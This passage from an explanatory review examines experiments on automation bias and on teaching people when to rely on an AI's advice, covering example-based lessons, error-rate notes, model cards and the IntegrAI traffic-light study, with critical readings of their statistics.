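Seeing the AI fail repeatedly did not help these participants either. They evidently noticed the bad advice, because their trust fell and did not return to its earlier level. But they performed no better after the advice improved than before it got worse, with a d′ of about 2.0 both times. An operator who doubts the system in the simulator can open a reading that shows whether it is right, whereas these participants could only look at the photograph again.

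### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an influential review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They gave attention a central role and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one.

The experiments support this conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. Two of the 11 students who had seen missed alarms in training still made an omission error at each later missed alarm, and Skitka's best-trained group still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. General instructions to verify or be sceptical also failed, which fits the conclusion.

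The claim is too strong if it means that training makes no difference. Experiencing a failure cut omission errors from 80% to 18.2% in one experiment and commission errors from 20.4% to 4.5% in another. Skitka's explanation of the two errors cut commission errors by about a third. Manzey himself helped run both experiments on experience, and his 2012 paper recommends considering practical experience of failures when designing training.

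### From a simulator to a document

None of the plant-control experiments included a group that read a worked failure example. The warned participants heard only that the aid might fail, while the others learned which function failed and also experienced the failure. The advantage of experience could therefore come from the specific information, the experience itself or both. Researchers could test whether the information alone is enough by showing another group a written case in which the aid raised no alarm. If it were, a good document could provide much of the benefit of training. Skitka's result gives some reason for hope, since a spoken explanation reduced one kind of error.

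The plant-control experiments also did not report how often people rejected correct diagnoses, only how often they trusted the aid when it was wrong. This omission matters less in the simulator than elsewhere, because people can confirm a correct diagnosis by checking it carefully. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference in decision time between people who had experienced a failure and people who had not, so the extra checking added little time. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer to a legal question may need an hour to check it, and may discard a correct answer instead.

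Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that people develop habits of reliance over months or years in real work, while participants in their experiments had to develop them within hours. The participants were engineering students who had spent at least four hours learning the system and knew that researchers were observing them. The effect of one early failure on checking lasted for 20 correct diagnoses over two hours, but a user may read a model card months before encountering the failure it describes.

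## Teaching by selected examples: a question-answering experiment

Trainees in the plant-control experiments experienced an aid's failures but did not study worked examples of them. Mozannar and colleagues built a lesson around such examples. An algorithm picked a few cases that an AI had gotten right or wrong, and people worked through them before using the AI on new questions.

### What one lesson contained

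Participants read two Wikipedia paragraphs and answered a question that required facts from both. The questions came from HotpotQA, a public collection. The researchers deleted one supporting sentence from each passage. The answer was always still in the text, but readers could not always work out which phrase it was, which gave them a reason to consult the AI.

For each question, people could mark their own answer in the passage or press a button to let the AI answer. They could not see the AI's answer before choosing, so their decision depended on what they believed about the AI rather than on whether its answer looked plausible. This design also rules out calculating RAIR or RSR, which require users to give a first answer and then have a chance to change it.

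The paper's sample lesson asks which of two plant genera is native to more continents. The user answers the question or hands it to the AI, then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. The user is then shown two more questions and a list of words typical of similar cases, such as "species", "shrubs" and "flowering". The AI gets the question about a chemical in citrus fruit wrong, and a note says that it is wrong on all examples as similar as this one. It gets the question about an aquifer in Nebraska right, which represents less similar cases. Finally, the user writes down a lesson, here that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geology or geography. The user's written lessons stayed on screen during the test.

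The word list in this lesson is entirely about plants, so "chemistry" probably came from the citrus question. The user could not tell whether the AI also failed on chemistry questions unrelated to plants.

### How the algorithm chooses examples

Mozannar and colleagues treat the user as having two separate abilities: answering questions and deciding when to defer, which means letting the AI answer. The final answer is

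M(Z, A) = the AI's answer if r(Z, A) = 1, and the user's own answer if r(Z, A) = 0

where Z is what the user sees of the case, A is whatever the AI communicates, and r is the user's rule for deferring. The model assumes that teaching changes only r and that users get no better at the task itself.

Each teaching example zᵢ changes r only for cases similar enough to it. The researchers call the similarity threshold γᵢ the radius, although a higher value gives a smaller region. When several examples apply to a case, the share of the vote for deferring is

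Σ K(z, zᵢ)rᵢ ÷ Σ K(z, zᵢ)

where K is the similarity between the case and an example, and rᵢ is 1 if the example taught the user to defer and 0 if it taught the opposite. For example, a question might have a similarity of 0.9 to an example that taught "answer this yourself" and 0.6 to one that taught "defer". The vote for deferring is 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 40%, so the user answers.

Each example should teach users to rely on the AI when its expected loss (the average penalty for mistakes) on that case is lower than theirs, and on their own judgment when it is higher. Cases the AI handles well can also be teaching examples, because some users defer to the AI too rarely.

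The algorithm starts with no examples. It tries each available case with each possible radius, calculates how many mistakes a user would make on a large set of labeled cases after learning that lesson, and keeps the pair that reduces the loss most:

(z, γ) = argmin L(D ∪ {(z, γ)})

D is the set of examples chosen so far, and L is the total loss. The algorithm adds the new example to D and repeats the step. It is called greedy because it picks the best next example each time instead of comparing whole sets. An example that repeats an earlier lesson does not reduce the loss further, because the earlier lesson already removed those mistakes.

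A further condition requires that the same decision be right for at least a share α of the cases in each region. When α = 1, a region has no exceptions, and the researchers prove that the greedy set then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the loss reduction possible with the best set of the same size. If the best nine examples would cut 40 mistakes to 10, the greedy nine would leave no more than about 21. But the proof applies to a user who adopts the algorithm's radius, and real users choose their own.

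The two contrasting questions in each lesson are meant to influence that choice. One is the least similar question still inside the region, and the other lies just outside it and calls for the opposite decision. If the outside question called for the same decision, the algorithm could usually have widened the region to include it. Together, the two questions show the user only roughly where the lesson stops applying, because the algorithm measures similarity with a numerical representation of the text, and many rules in ordinary language would separate a question about citrus chemistry from one about a Nebraskan aquifer.

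### What the wrong radius costs

Suppose an AI is wrong on 80 of the 100 questions in its true failure region, and a user working alone has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. From an example of these failures, the user learns to reject the AI's answers on similar questions, but may apply this lesson to too few questions or too many.

| Where the user rejects the AI | Correct if the AI answers | Correct if the user answers | Change |
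|---|---|---|---|
| 20 typical questions in the region | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| All 100 questions in the region | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| 300 questions, including those 100 | 200 | 150 | −50 |

In the last row, the AI is wrong on 100 of the 300 questions, so only 20 of its errors are among the 200 questions outside the region. The user gains 30 correct answers inside the region and loses 80 outside it. The user loses 0.4 correct answers on average (0.9 for the AI minus 0.5 for the user) each time they apply the lesson to a question outside the region, so the lesson does more harm than good once they apply it to more than 75 of those questions.

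Applying a lesson too narrowly wastes most of its value but still leaves the user better off than before, while applying it too widely can leave them worse off than if they had learned nothing. The loss from applying it too widely depends on the user's own ability. A user who is right 90% of the time would lose nothing on the extra 200 questions, because the AI is also right on 90% of them.

### The HotpotQA experiment

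Mozannar and colleagues first examined a real AI model, one of the best on HotpotQA at the time, but found only a few small regions of the data where it often failed, so they simulated an AI instead. They sorted the questions into 11 topics by the similarity of their passages and randomly chose whether the AI would be always right or always wrong on each topic. This let them check whether the lessons people wrote were correct.

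The researchers recruited 150 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups. The first group completed nine full lessons. The second group also solved nine questions, received feedback and wrote lessons, but with examples selected by LIME, a method for estimating which words most affect a model's output. This group saw important words highlighted and then viewed nine more examples, without the contrasting questions or the list of typical words. The third group had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

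Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. The researchers scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "Kansas City" and someone marks "Kansas City Missouri", two of their three words are correct and none are missing, so the F1 is 80%.

| | Full lessons | LIME lessons | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
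|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on all questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 on questions users answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 on questions handed to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions handed to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |
| Handed over when the AI was right (approximate) | 60% | 47% | 61% |
| Handed over when the AI was wrong (approximate) | 51% | 44% | 39% |

The last two rows follow from the others, because the AI's answers were either fully right or fully wrong. They show that the lessons helped people only a little in choosing which questions to give the AI. People with full lessons gave it 60% of the questions it would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong. If they had pressed the button at random, the two figures would have been equal.

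They did better on the questions they kept, outscoring both other groups by about ten points, a statistically significant difference. On the questions handed to the AI, the untaught group did significantly better. The researchers suggest that some of these people answered the question in their heads, saw that the AI agreed, and pressed the button to avoid marking the text. They conclude that teaching helped people know when not to defer, but did not help them know when to defer.

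Overall, participants who received the full lessons scored almost the same as those who received no teaching. In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant’s predictions?*, Mozannar interpreted this as evidence that taught participants could simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it. The experiment can't establish that, because no group had neither the teaching nor the AI's answer. Seeing the answer may have helped very little, in which case taught participants could have matched the untaught group without being able to simulate the answer. The researchers also didn't measure how well people did without the AI, so we don't know whether it helped any of the groups. All three groups scored higher than the AI alone, which scored 46.7.

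### Half the participants found the pattern

The correct lesson always had the form "the AI is good (or bad) at this topic". As one check, the researchers read each participant's lessons without knowing their test score. In the full-lesson group, 25 of the 50 people drew the right lessons. Another 14 wrote about the type of question or answer, or made the lesson too broad or too narrow, such as writing that the AI was good at "people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote lessons that the researchers could not understand.

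With LIME's examples, only 14 of 50 people drew the right lessons. People were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the difference between them (p = 0.02) is good evidence that the full lessons taught the pattern better. The experiment doesn't show why, because the groups differed in the choice of examples, the contrasting questions and the word lists.

Within the full-lesson group, participants who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 and the others 53.5, also a significant difference. Mozannar told MIT News, "When teaching is successful, it has a significant impact." But this comparison was not randomized. Careful readers would probably write more accurate lessons and also find more answers in a difficult passage, so the gap could appear even if the teaching was useless.

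The scores fit that explanation at least as well. On questions they answered themselves, people with accurate lessons scored 73.9 and the others scored 60.6. Those with accurate lessons may have been better at choosing which questions to keep, or they may have been better readers. People with inaccurate lessons also scored lower overall than the untaught group, either because the teaching harmed them or because they were weaker at the task to begin with. Comparing the more successful half of the taught group with the whole untaught group therefore exaggerates the benefit of teaching.

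A fairer test would give a random half of the participants the correct rule. Still, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software write the descriptions instead of asking users to work them out, because few of the users' lessons had been accurate.

Even people who had drawn the right lessons often failed to apply them, though their own notes were on the screen. By the same calculation as in the table, they handed over about 61% of the questions the AI would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong. Some of the wrong handovers may be harmless, because someone who can't answer a question loses nothing by giving it to an AI that can't answer it. But they also kept about 39% of the questions the AI was certain to get right. A user who could answer 60% of questions alone and followed the correct rule perfectly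 would get all seven of the questions the AI answers correctly and about five of the other eight, or 79% in total. The people with accurate lessons scored far below that.

### What a simulated AI leaves out

An AI that always fails on a topic is much easier to learn about than a real one, especially when the lesson states that the AI is wrong on all similar examples. Even under these conditions, only half of the participants found the pattern, which is discouraging. Real errors may also have no pattern worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues point out that if a language model's errors are scattered over many small types, users will have too many lessons to remember, and each will be useful too rarely.

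The simulated AI was also unusually inaccurate. It was wrong on more than half of the test questions, so becoming suspicious of it in general would have harmed a participant's decisions much less than it would with a more accurate AI.

The experiment may understate what the method can do, because the algorithm works best with information about where users are likely to go wrong, and Mozannar and colleagues ran it without any for their participants. They had tested the importance of this information on simulated users who were more accurate than the AI but deferred to it too often. Without teaching, these users' accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below that of an ideal rule for deferring. Thirty examples reduced the gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had the users' error rates and their prior rule for deferring, but only to 13.5 points without the error rates. Leaving out the prior rule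 made little difference. A developer who writes one set of failure examples for everyone is in much the same position as the algorithm without the error rates, since novices and experts need different lessons.

### Learning to predict an AI's answers about images

An earlier experiment gave people far more examples and a less demanding task. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a model that answers questions about images. The researchers picked seven questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?", and showed each participant one of them, paired with 100 different images. Mozannar and colleagues mistakenly describe the study as teaching people with seven handpicked examples.

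In one version, participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly. For the first 50 images, some learned after each prediction whether the model had been right. They did not see its answer, so the feedback was less than a full failure example. On the next 50 images, without feedback, these participants predicted correctly about 75.8% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who never got feedback. Always predicting success would have scored 58.3%.

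Other participants predicted the model's exact answer, and the feedback then showed it to them. Their accuracy on new images was 51.1%, compared with 21.3% without feedback. Always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%, so they had learned more than which answer was most common. People who saw the question about counting, for instance, realised that the model was bad at detailed counting and based its number on the general layout of the scene.

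The researchers also showed some participants how confident the model was, or which parts of the image had most influenced its answer. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions, with or without feedback. Seeing what the model got right and wrong was more useful than either explanation.

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, shows some of what the feedback had to correct. People with no experience of the model expected it to succeed on about 75% of questions, but it succeeded on 61.5%. They were often confident about counting questions, which such models handled badly. The paper reports the same gains from feedback, but the comparison included only 28 people across both prediction tasks, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

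Fifty examples of a single question are also far more than any model card offers, and participants only predicted the model's behaviour, without using its answers to make decisions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left for future work whether better predictions lead to better joint decisions. The HotpotQA participants who ignored their own accurate notes are a reason not to assume that they do.

In the 2017 version, 14 people also trained on groups of four to 16 images for which the model had given the same answer, instead of on single images. The groups made patterns easier to see, and people guessed the model's answer 68.7% of the time during training, compared with 49.3% for those who trained on single images. But when they then had to predict answers for single images, they were right only 41.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those who had trained on single images. Chandrasekaran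 and colleagues suggest that looking for what a group of images had in common distracted people from the details of each one. A tutorial page that groups similar failures could likewise seem clear to readers but prepare them poorly for the single cases they will meet.

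## Error rates for particular kinds of case: reviews, satellite images and birds

In the question-answering experiment, people had to work out for themselves from the lessons where the AI failed. Cabrera and colleagues instead told people how often the AI was right on a particular kind of case, and displayed this on screen whenever a case of that kind came up. They call this a "behavior description", their term for any detail of how an AI performs on a subgroup of cases. Unlike explanations, which try to show why an AI gave an answer, behavior descriptions cover only what the AI tends to get right or wrong.

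The notes in this experiment described failure patterns and gave their error rates, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They included no worked failure examples, so the experiment tests whether specific information helps without an illustration.

### A mock AI with two weak spots

The researchers recruited 225 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each one of three tasks. Some judged whether Chicago hotel reviews were truthful or deceptive, some sorted satellite images into ten classes, and some identified birds from ten species. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the same kind of answers with notes on the AI's weak spots. The researchers later excluded 16 people, most for failing an attention check.

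Everyone labeled 30 items. The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could fix how many errors each person saw:

| | AI's right answers | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 19 of 20 | Any | Any | Any |
| First weak group | 2 of 5 | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus and house wrens |
| Second weak group | 1 of 5 | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

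Notes appeared only on the ten items in the weak groups, so participants didn't have to remember a pattern or recognise when it applied, as readers of a model card would have to. The notes also covered seven of the AI's eight errors, a far larger share than most developers could hope to cover.

Both groups of participants with an AI heard that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items (73%). Cabrera and colleagues explain that the task would have been too long if the AI had been 90% accurate overall and still very weak on two kinds of case. They argue that the mismatch shouldn't affect comparisons between the two groups, since both heard the same figure. But it does affect how much benefit to expect elsewhere. With the same error rates for each kind of case, an AI would be 90% accurate overall if the weak kinds made up about 8% of cases instead of a third. Better decisions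 on flagged cases would then raise team accuracy only about a quarter as much as in the experiment.

For the images, the notes resembled "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time", which tells the user both that the AI is probably wrong and which answer is probably right. Such a note would be harder to display at the right moment in a real system. Software can count the words in a review, but the researchers defined the image groups by the correct label, which a real system doesn't have. Developers would have to display the note whenever the AI named one of the two woodpeckers, which would work well only if the AI rarely confused them with other birds.

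### Results in the three tasks

| | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with notes, compared with no AI | About 14 points better (6 to 22) | No significant difference | About 8 points better (0 to 16) |
| AI with notes, compared with AI without notes | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Weak groups where notes clearly helped people correct the AI | None | None | Woodpeckers |

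The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the estimates are their midpoints. For birds, the interval only just excludes zero (p = 0.048).

Cabrera and colleagues predicted that people with notes would be more accurate than people with no AI and than people with the AI alone. They report partial support, because the notes group did significantly better than the group with no AI in two of the three tasks. That comparison combines the benefit of the AI's answers with the benefit of the notes. Comparing the notes group with the group that had the AI alone isolates the effect of the notes, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so the result does not show that the notes were useless.

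The woodpeckers provide the best evidence that notes can help people correct an AI. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on these birds than people working alone. People who also saw the notes did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. Testing six weak groups raised the odds of a chance finding, but this result (p = 0.002) remains significant after a correction for six tests.

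The notes group was also more accurate on birds overall than both the unaided group and the AI, which is Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance. The group did not meet that standard on reviews, where no group matched the AI's 73% accuracy.

Participants also rated how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it and how likely they were to use it again. These ratings were mostly favorable, and the notes made no significant difference to any of them. Cabrera and colleagues had expected the notes to raise the ratings. The experiment also found no clear sign that telling users about the AI's failures lowered their opinion of it.

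In the notes groups, accuracy rose significantly over the 30 items for reviews (by about 18 percentage points from the first item to the last) and for birds (by about 9 points). Cabrera and colleagues conclude that people improve more quickly with notes. However, they also report that people with the AI alone improved at a similar rate on birds, which weakens this conclusion. For reviews, the two AI groups were about equally accurate at first, and the notes group pulled ahead only later. If that pattern is real, people need practice to use such notes well, which would be a problem for a document they read only once.

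### When knowing about an error helps

The notes helped with woodpeckers but not with reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest the notes on reviews were not actionable enough, because people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. Reading the review again would have been little help. The reviews came from a collection that Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, had built from genuine reviews and from fakes they had paid people to write. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right on 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1%, and only the first did significantly better than guessing. All three tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12% deceptive, when half were. People working alone in Cabrera's experiment did no better, at 56%.

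But participants could have done well on the flagged reviews without being able to judge them. There are only two possible labels, so an AI that is right 20% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the user reverses its answers. The table shows the expected results if someone accepts the AI's answers on the 20 ordinary reviews and handles the flagged ones in different ways:

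| What the user does with the ten flagged reviews | Right on those ten | Right on all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's label | 3 | 22 |
| Judges the review themselves, at 56% accuracy | 5.6 | 24.6 |
| Reverses the AI's label | 7 | 26 |

The notes group averaged about 21 of 30 correct, fewer than with any of these strategies. They got about four more reviews right than people without the AI, and nearly all of that gain came from the ordinary reviews. Either people did not see that they should reverse the label or they were unwilling to. Reversing it means calling a review fake purely because of a percentage, which is odd to do after finding the review convincing and seeing the AI agree. A note that spelled out the step, such as "for reviews like this one, the opposite of the AI's answer is usually right", might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one.

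Participants could confirm the woodpecker correction by looking at the bird. A red-headed woodpecker's whole head is red, while a red-bellied woodpecker has red only on the crown and the back of the neck. Participants had seen labeled examples before they started and could tell the two species apart when working alone, but they stopped doing so when an AI supplied an answer. The note prompted them to use knowledge they already had. It did not clearly help with the wrens, possibly because the AI made fewer errors on them or because the two wren species are harder to distinguish.

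The satellite images were so easy that people working alone got about 90% of them right. Cabrera and colleagues believe that people who had the AI but no notes noticed and corrected its errors without prompting, so the notes had little to add. Notes therefore seem most useful for errors that users could correct but would otherwise overlook. Perhaps few errors meet both conditions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* makes a related point about confidence scores, which estimate how likely each of an AI's answers is to be correct.

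That 2026 paper describes an earlier experiment in which the scores made people more likely to accept the AI's high-confidence answers than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

Even with the woodpeckers, the notes only brought people back to about the level they reached alone. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, report a similar limit for a plain accuracy figure. Their 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. After guessing who was telling the truth, participants saw an AI's guess and could keep their own or switch. One version of the AI was right on one transcript in five, and some participants learned this before deciding. They switched to its guess in 14% of cases, compared with 22% for people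 who did not know. The uninformed group ended up five percentage points less accurate than their own first guesses, while the informed group's accuracy did not fall.

That benefit is uncertain because the two groups finished almost level, at 25% for the informed and 26% for the uninformed. The uninformed group lost more only because its first guesses had been better. The experiment is stronger evidence that a low accuracy figure makes people switch less often. Participants expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, and telling them so when a version was that accurate did not significantly change how often they switched. A note that the AI is weak on one kind of case may likewise have little effect unless the AI does worse there than users already assume.

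### Relying more on cases without a note

Cabrera and colleagues had expected the notes to help people correct errors, but concluded that the notes more consistently made people rely on the AI for the ordinary items, which had no note. Their explanation is that errors confined to a few well-defined groups make the rest of the AI's answers look more dependable.

In this experiment, people would have been justified in relying more on the AI for the ordinary items. The AI was right 73% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on items outside the weak groups. People who couldn't tell the weak groups from the rest had only the overall rate to go on, while those who saw the notes could infer that the AI did much better on items without one.

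The statistics support this effect only weakly. For the ordinary items, the researchers report that each AI group did better than the group without an AI. On reviews, the advantage was about 13.5 points for people with the AI alone and 20.5 for people who also had notes. That 7-point difference is between one and two reviews out of 20. Judging by the width of the published intervals, the uncertainty around it runs from roughly −4 to +18 points, so it could easily be due to chance. On satellite images the difference was about one point, and on birds the researchers found no significant difference between the two AI groups. They also inferred reliance from accuracy, which is reasonable when the AI is right on 19 items out of 20, but people who read the reviews more carefully would also have scored higher.

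Research on news provides better evidence that warnings affect people's view of unmarked items. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed headlines to 5,271 people and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but also made headlines without a warning seem more accurate. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the same pattern appeared in people's willingness to consider sharing headlines. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect on unmarked headlines disappeared and even slightly reversed, because people no longer assumed that unmarked headlines had passed a check.

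The same inference could mislead users of an AI whose developers have found only some of its weak spots. Suppose Cabrera's mock AI had come with notes on short reviews but not on reviews full of exclamation marks. The 25 reviews without a note would then have contained five errors instead of one, and users who had become more willing to accept unflagged answers would have accepted more of those errors. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a method for highlighting the uncertain parts of a language model's answer, warns that users who see some passages highlighted may assume that someone has checked the others. The risk is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim every time it answers, because the method then treats the claim as certain.

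Developers could reduce the risk by stating which kinds of case they have tested and found reliable, much as the verified labels did for headlines. Cabrera and colleagues note that behavior descriptions could also point out where an AI does much better than people.

### Three principles for writing notes

Cabrera and colleagues drew three design principles from earlier research and followed them when they wrote their notes:

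- **Actionable:** the note should help users decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead.
- **Simple:** the note should be short and easy to remember. Earlier experiments had found that people form better mental models of an AI when its errors are simple to define, and that too much detail about a model makes its errors harder to spot.
- **Significant:** developers should write notes only for failures that are common or have serious consequences. People who see warnings constantly begin to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

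All the notes were meant to follow these principles, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The results do give some support to the first principle, since the one clear success came from a note that narrowed ten species down to two.

The principles can also conflict. A participant who had the AI but no notes wrote that it was good at the main class of bird but might get the subclass wrong. This rule is simpler than a list of confusable pairs, and it would also alert users to look-alike species the researchers had not flagged. But it is less actionable, because it doesn't identify which other species to consider.

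### Why developers do not simply fix known failures

Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers can't correct a known fault in an AI, such as failing on short reviews, the way they would correct a line of ordinary code, because modern AI systems learn from data. In interviews they cite, practitioners described fixing one problem only to see the model fail in unrelated ways, and some avoided updates for that reason. Retraining can also require a lot of new data, which is expensive and sometimes hard to find, as with recordings of less common accents. Notes that warn users about a fault let them work with the imperfect system in the meantime. Notes are also useful after a repair, because an update can invalidate what users have learned about the old version, and developers can issue revised notes with the new one.

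This answer explains why a model may keep its faults, but it leaves out an easier fix. Software that can recognise a review with more than three exclamation marks in order to display a note can also reverse the AI's label on that review. With the error rates in the experiment, the reversed label would be right four times out of five, and users would not have to work anything out. Where an AI is right about half the time, reversing its answers gains nothing, so a note makes more sense, provided the user has information about the case that the AI lacks.

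## Examples with a described rule: detecting traffic lights

In a 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues combined the descriptions of failure patterns that Cabrera's notes had used with the kind of examples given in the question-answering lessons. Each lesson showed people an example and then described the kind of case it came from. They also used a real AI this time, a model that detects traffic lights in photographs taken from a car. Software wrote the descriptions using a method called IntegrAI.

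### How IntegrAI finds a rule

The researchers began by measuring how often people without any teaching were right on their own and when they chose to rely on the AI. Twenty-five participants judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, first alone and then with the AI's answer on screen and a button marked "Use AI Answer". The data covered only 400 images, so the researchers trained a statistical model to estimate both measures for the rest of the collection.

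An algorithm then searches for regions, which are groups of similar images where people's habits cost them accuracy. It scores each region by its gain:

gain = Σ (loss under the user's habit − loss under the new rule)

The sum covers every image in the region, and the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The new rule is either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it". If a region has 200 images, and people get 150 right with their usual mix of using and ignoring the AI but would get 170 right by using it every time, the gain is 20.

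A list of the AI's weak spots would differ from these regions, because teaching people about a failure doesn't help if they already ignore the AI there, while teaching them about a strength they overlook may help a lot. As in the question-answering experiment, the algorithm adds regions one at a time and requires the best decision to be mostly the same within each. It also rejects regions that are very small or very large, or that bring too little gain.

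### How it puts the rule into words

A language model receives short captions for 15 images inside the region and five outside it, and summarises what sets the first group apart. The software then looks for counterexamples by picking the image outside the region that fits the summary best and the image inside that fits it worst. It adds captions for both, and the language model writes a new summary.

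The paper illustrates this with a region of empty highways at night. The first description mentions highways, night and various kinds of weather, but not the lack of traffic, because the captions mention cars only when they are present. The software then finds a busy city street at night, which resembles the description but lies outside the region. After two rounds of revision, the description specifies "a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

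In a separate test on photographs of everyday objects, the full method described a set of apple pictures as "apple", while a version that used no outside examples described them as "fruit". Across 73 objects, the full method's average score for similarity to the right word was slightly higher, at 68 out of 100 compared with 65.

The counterexamples are used to check whether a region's description picks out the right images, but the region itself may be wrong. To test this, Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and AIs with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that does well in clear weather, and compared IntegrAI's regions with the true ones. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. For road images, they report scores close to chance, 0.06 in the conference version of the paper and 0.02 in a longer version with different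 settings.

The regions can still be useful if they roughly separate out the images where the AI is more accurate than the user. In another simulation, a user who was right on 80% of road images without help would have been right on 82.2% by following ten of IntegrAI's rules exactly. Real people's errors are less random than the simulated user's, so rules based on real errors might improve accuracy more.

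### The human-AI card

Before using the AI, every participant saw a human-AI card, which is a model card that also reports how well people do the task. It stated that the AI was 78% accurate and people 72%, that the training photographs came from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the AI's input was a blurry image. It also listed the AI's accuracy on certain kinds of image:

| Kind of image | AI's accuracy |
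|---|---|
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Daytime or overcast | 75% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |

The first three rows show the largest differences, but these depend on how many traffic lights the image contains, which is what users are trying to find out. The other three figures are close to the average, so users have little reason to treat those images differently.

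The card contains a usable rule, but readers have to work it out. The AI was right on 78% of all images and 86% of those without a traffic light. About half the images had one, so the AI must have been right on about 70% of those. In 100 images, it would answer "yes" 42 times and be right 35 times (83%). It would answer "no" 58 times and be right 43 times (74%). Users should therefore be more suspicious of "no", and the card would have been easier to act on if it had included this.

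The card's accuracy figure for people may also have misled readers. It was six points below the AI's, but participants working alone in the main experiment were right 78.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI. The researchers left three of every 20 images sharp as attention checks and counted them in the scores, which may explain part of the difference between the card's figure and the participants' result.

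Everyone saw the card, including the group that had the AI but no lesson, so the card's own effect is unknown.

### What a lesson contained

The full training had ten lessons, one for each region. Each lesson began with a practice image from its region. The user saw the AI's answer, its confidence score, and a box around any traffic light it had found, and then either answered "yes" or "no" or used the AI's answer. Afterward, they learned whether they had been right and whether the AI had been right.

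Users then learned that the image belonged to a larger group. They saw a description of the group, advice either to rely on the AI or to ignore it, the accuracy of the AI and of people on such images, and a gallery of further examples. After the last lesson, users repeated the ones they had got wrong. Like the question-answering lessons, this design assumes that people judge new cases by their similarity to cases they remember.

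The training taught people about the AI's strengths as well as its failures. Lessons that advised relying on the AI used images where it did better than people. Even "ignore the AI" did not always mean that the AI was wrong, because the researchers counted this as the best decision whenever the AI did no better than the person, including when both were right. The paper doesn't report what share of the practice images showed failures.

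The night-time highway example also doesn't reliably show what the lessons taught. The rule in the paper's opening diagram is "Ignore AI" on highways at night, but the advice to users on a screen from the study is to rely on the AI for a region of mostly night-time highways.

### Results

The researchers recruited 50 people for each of four conditions through Prolific, a website for paid studies. One group worked both with and without the AI, and the group with the full lessons worked both with and without on-screen recommendations. These two groups completed both settings in random order. Everyone judged 20 images in each setting.

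| | Accuracy | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per image | Corrected p, against AI with no lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 | 0.455 |
| AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 | – |
| Full lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 | 0.042 |
| Examples and feedback only | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 | 0.261 |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 | 0.206 |
| Full lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 | 0.268 |

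The AI alone was right on 79.0% of the images. The full lessons raised people's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with no lesson. They were the only form of help with a statistically significant benefit, and people who took them also decided faster.

Based on the paper's standard errors, the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 9 points. Some of the measured benefit may also reflect a poor result in the comparison group, which did slightly worse with the AI than without it. People given the full lessons scored 4.1 points higher than people working alone, a difference that could still be due to chance. They were more accurate than both people alone and the AI alone, which is Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, but the evidence that this would happen again is weaker than the p-value of 0.042 suggests. The same method had no effect on accuracy when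 people answered exam questions.

### More use of the AI after learning its faults

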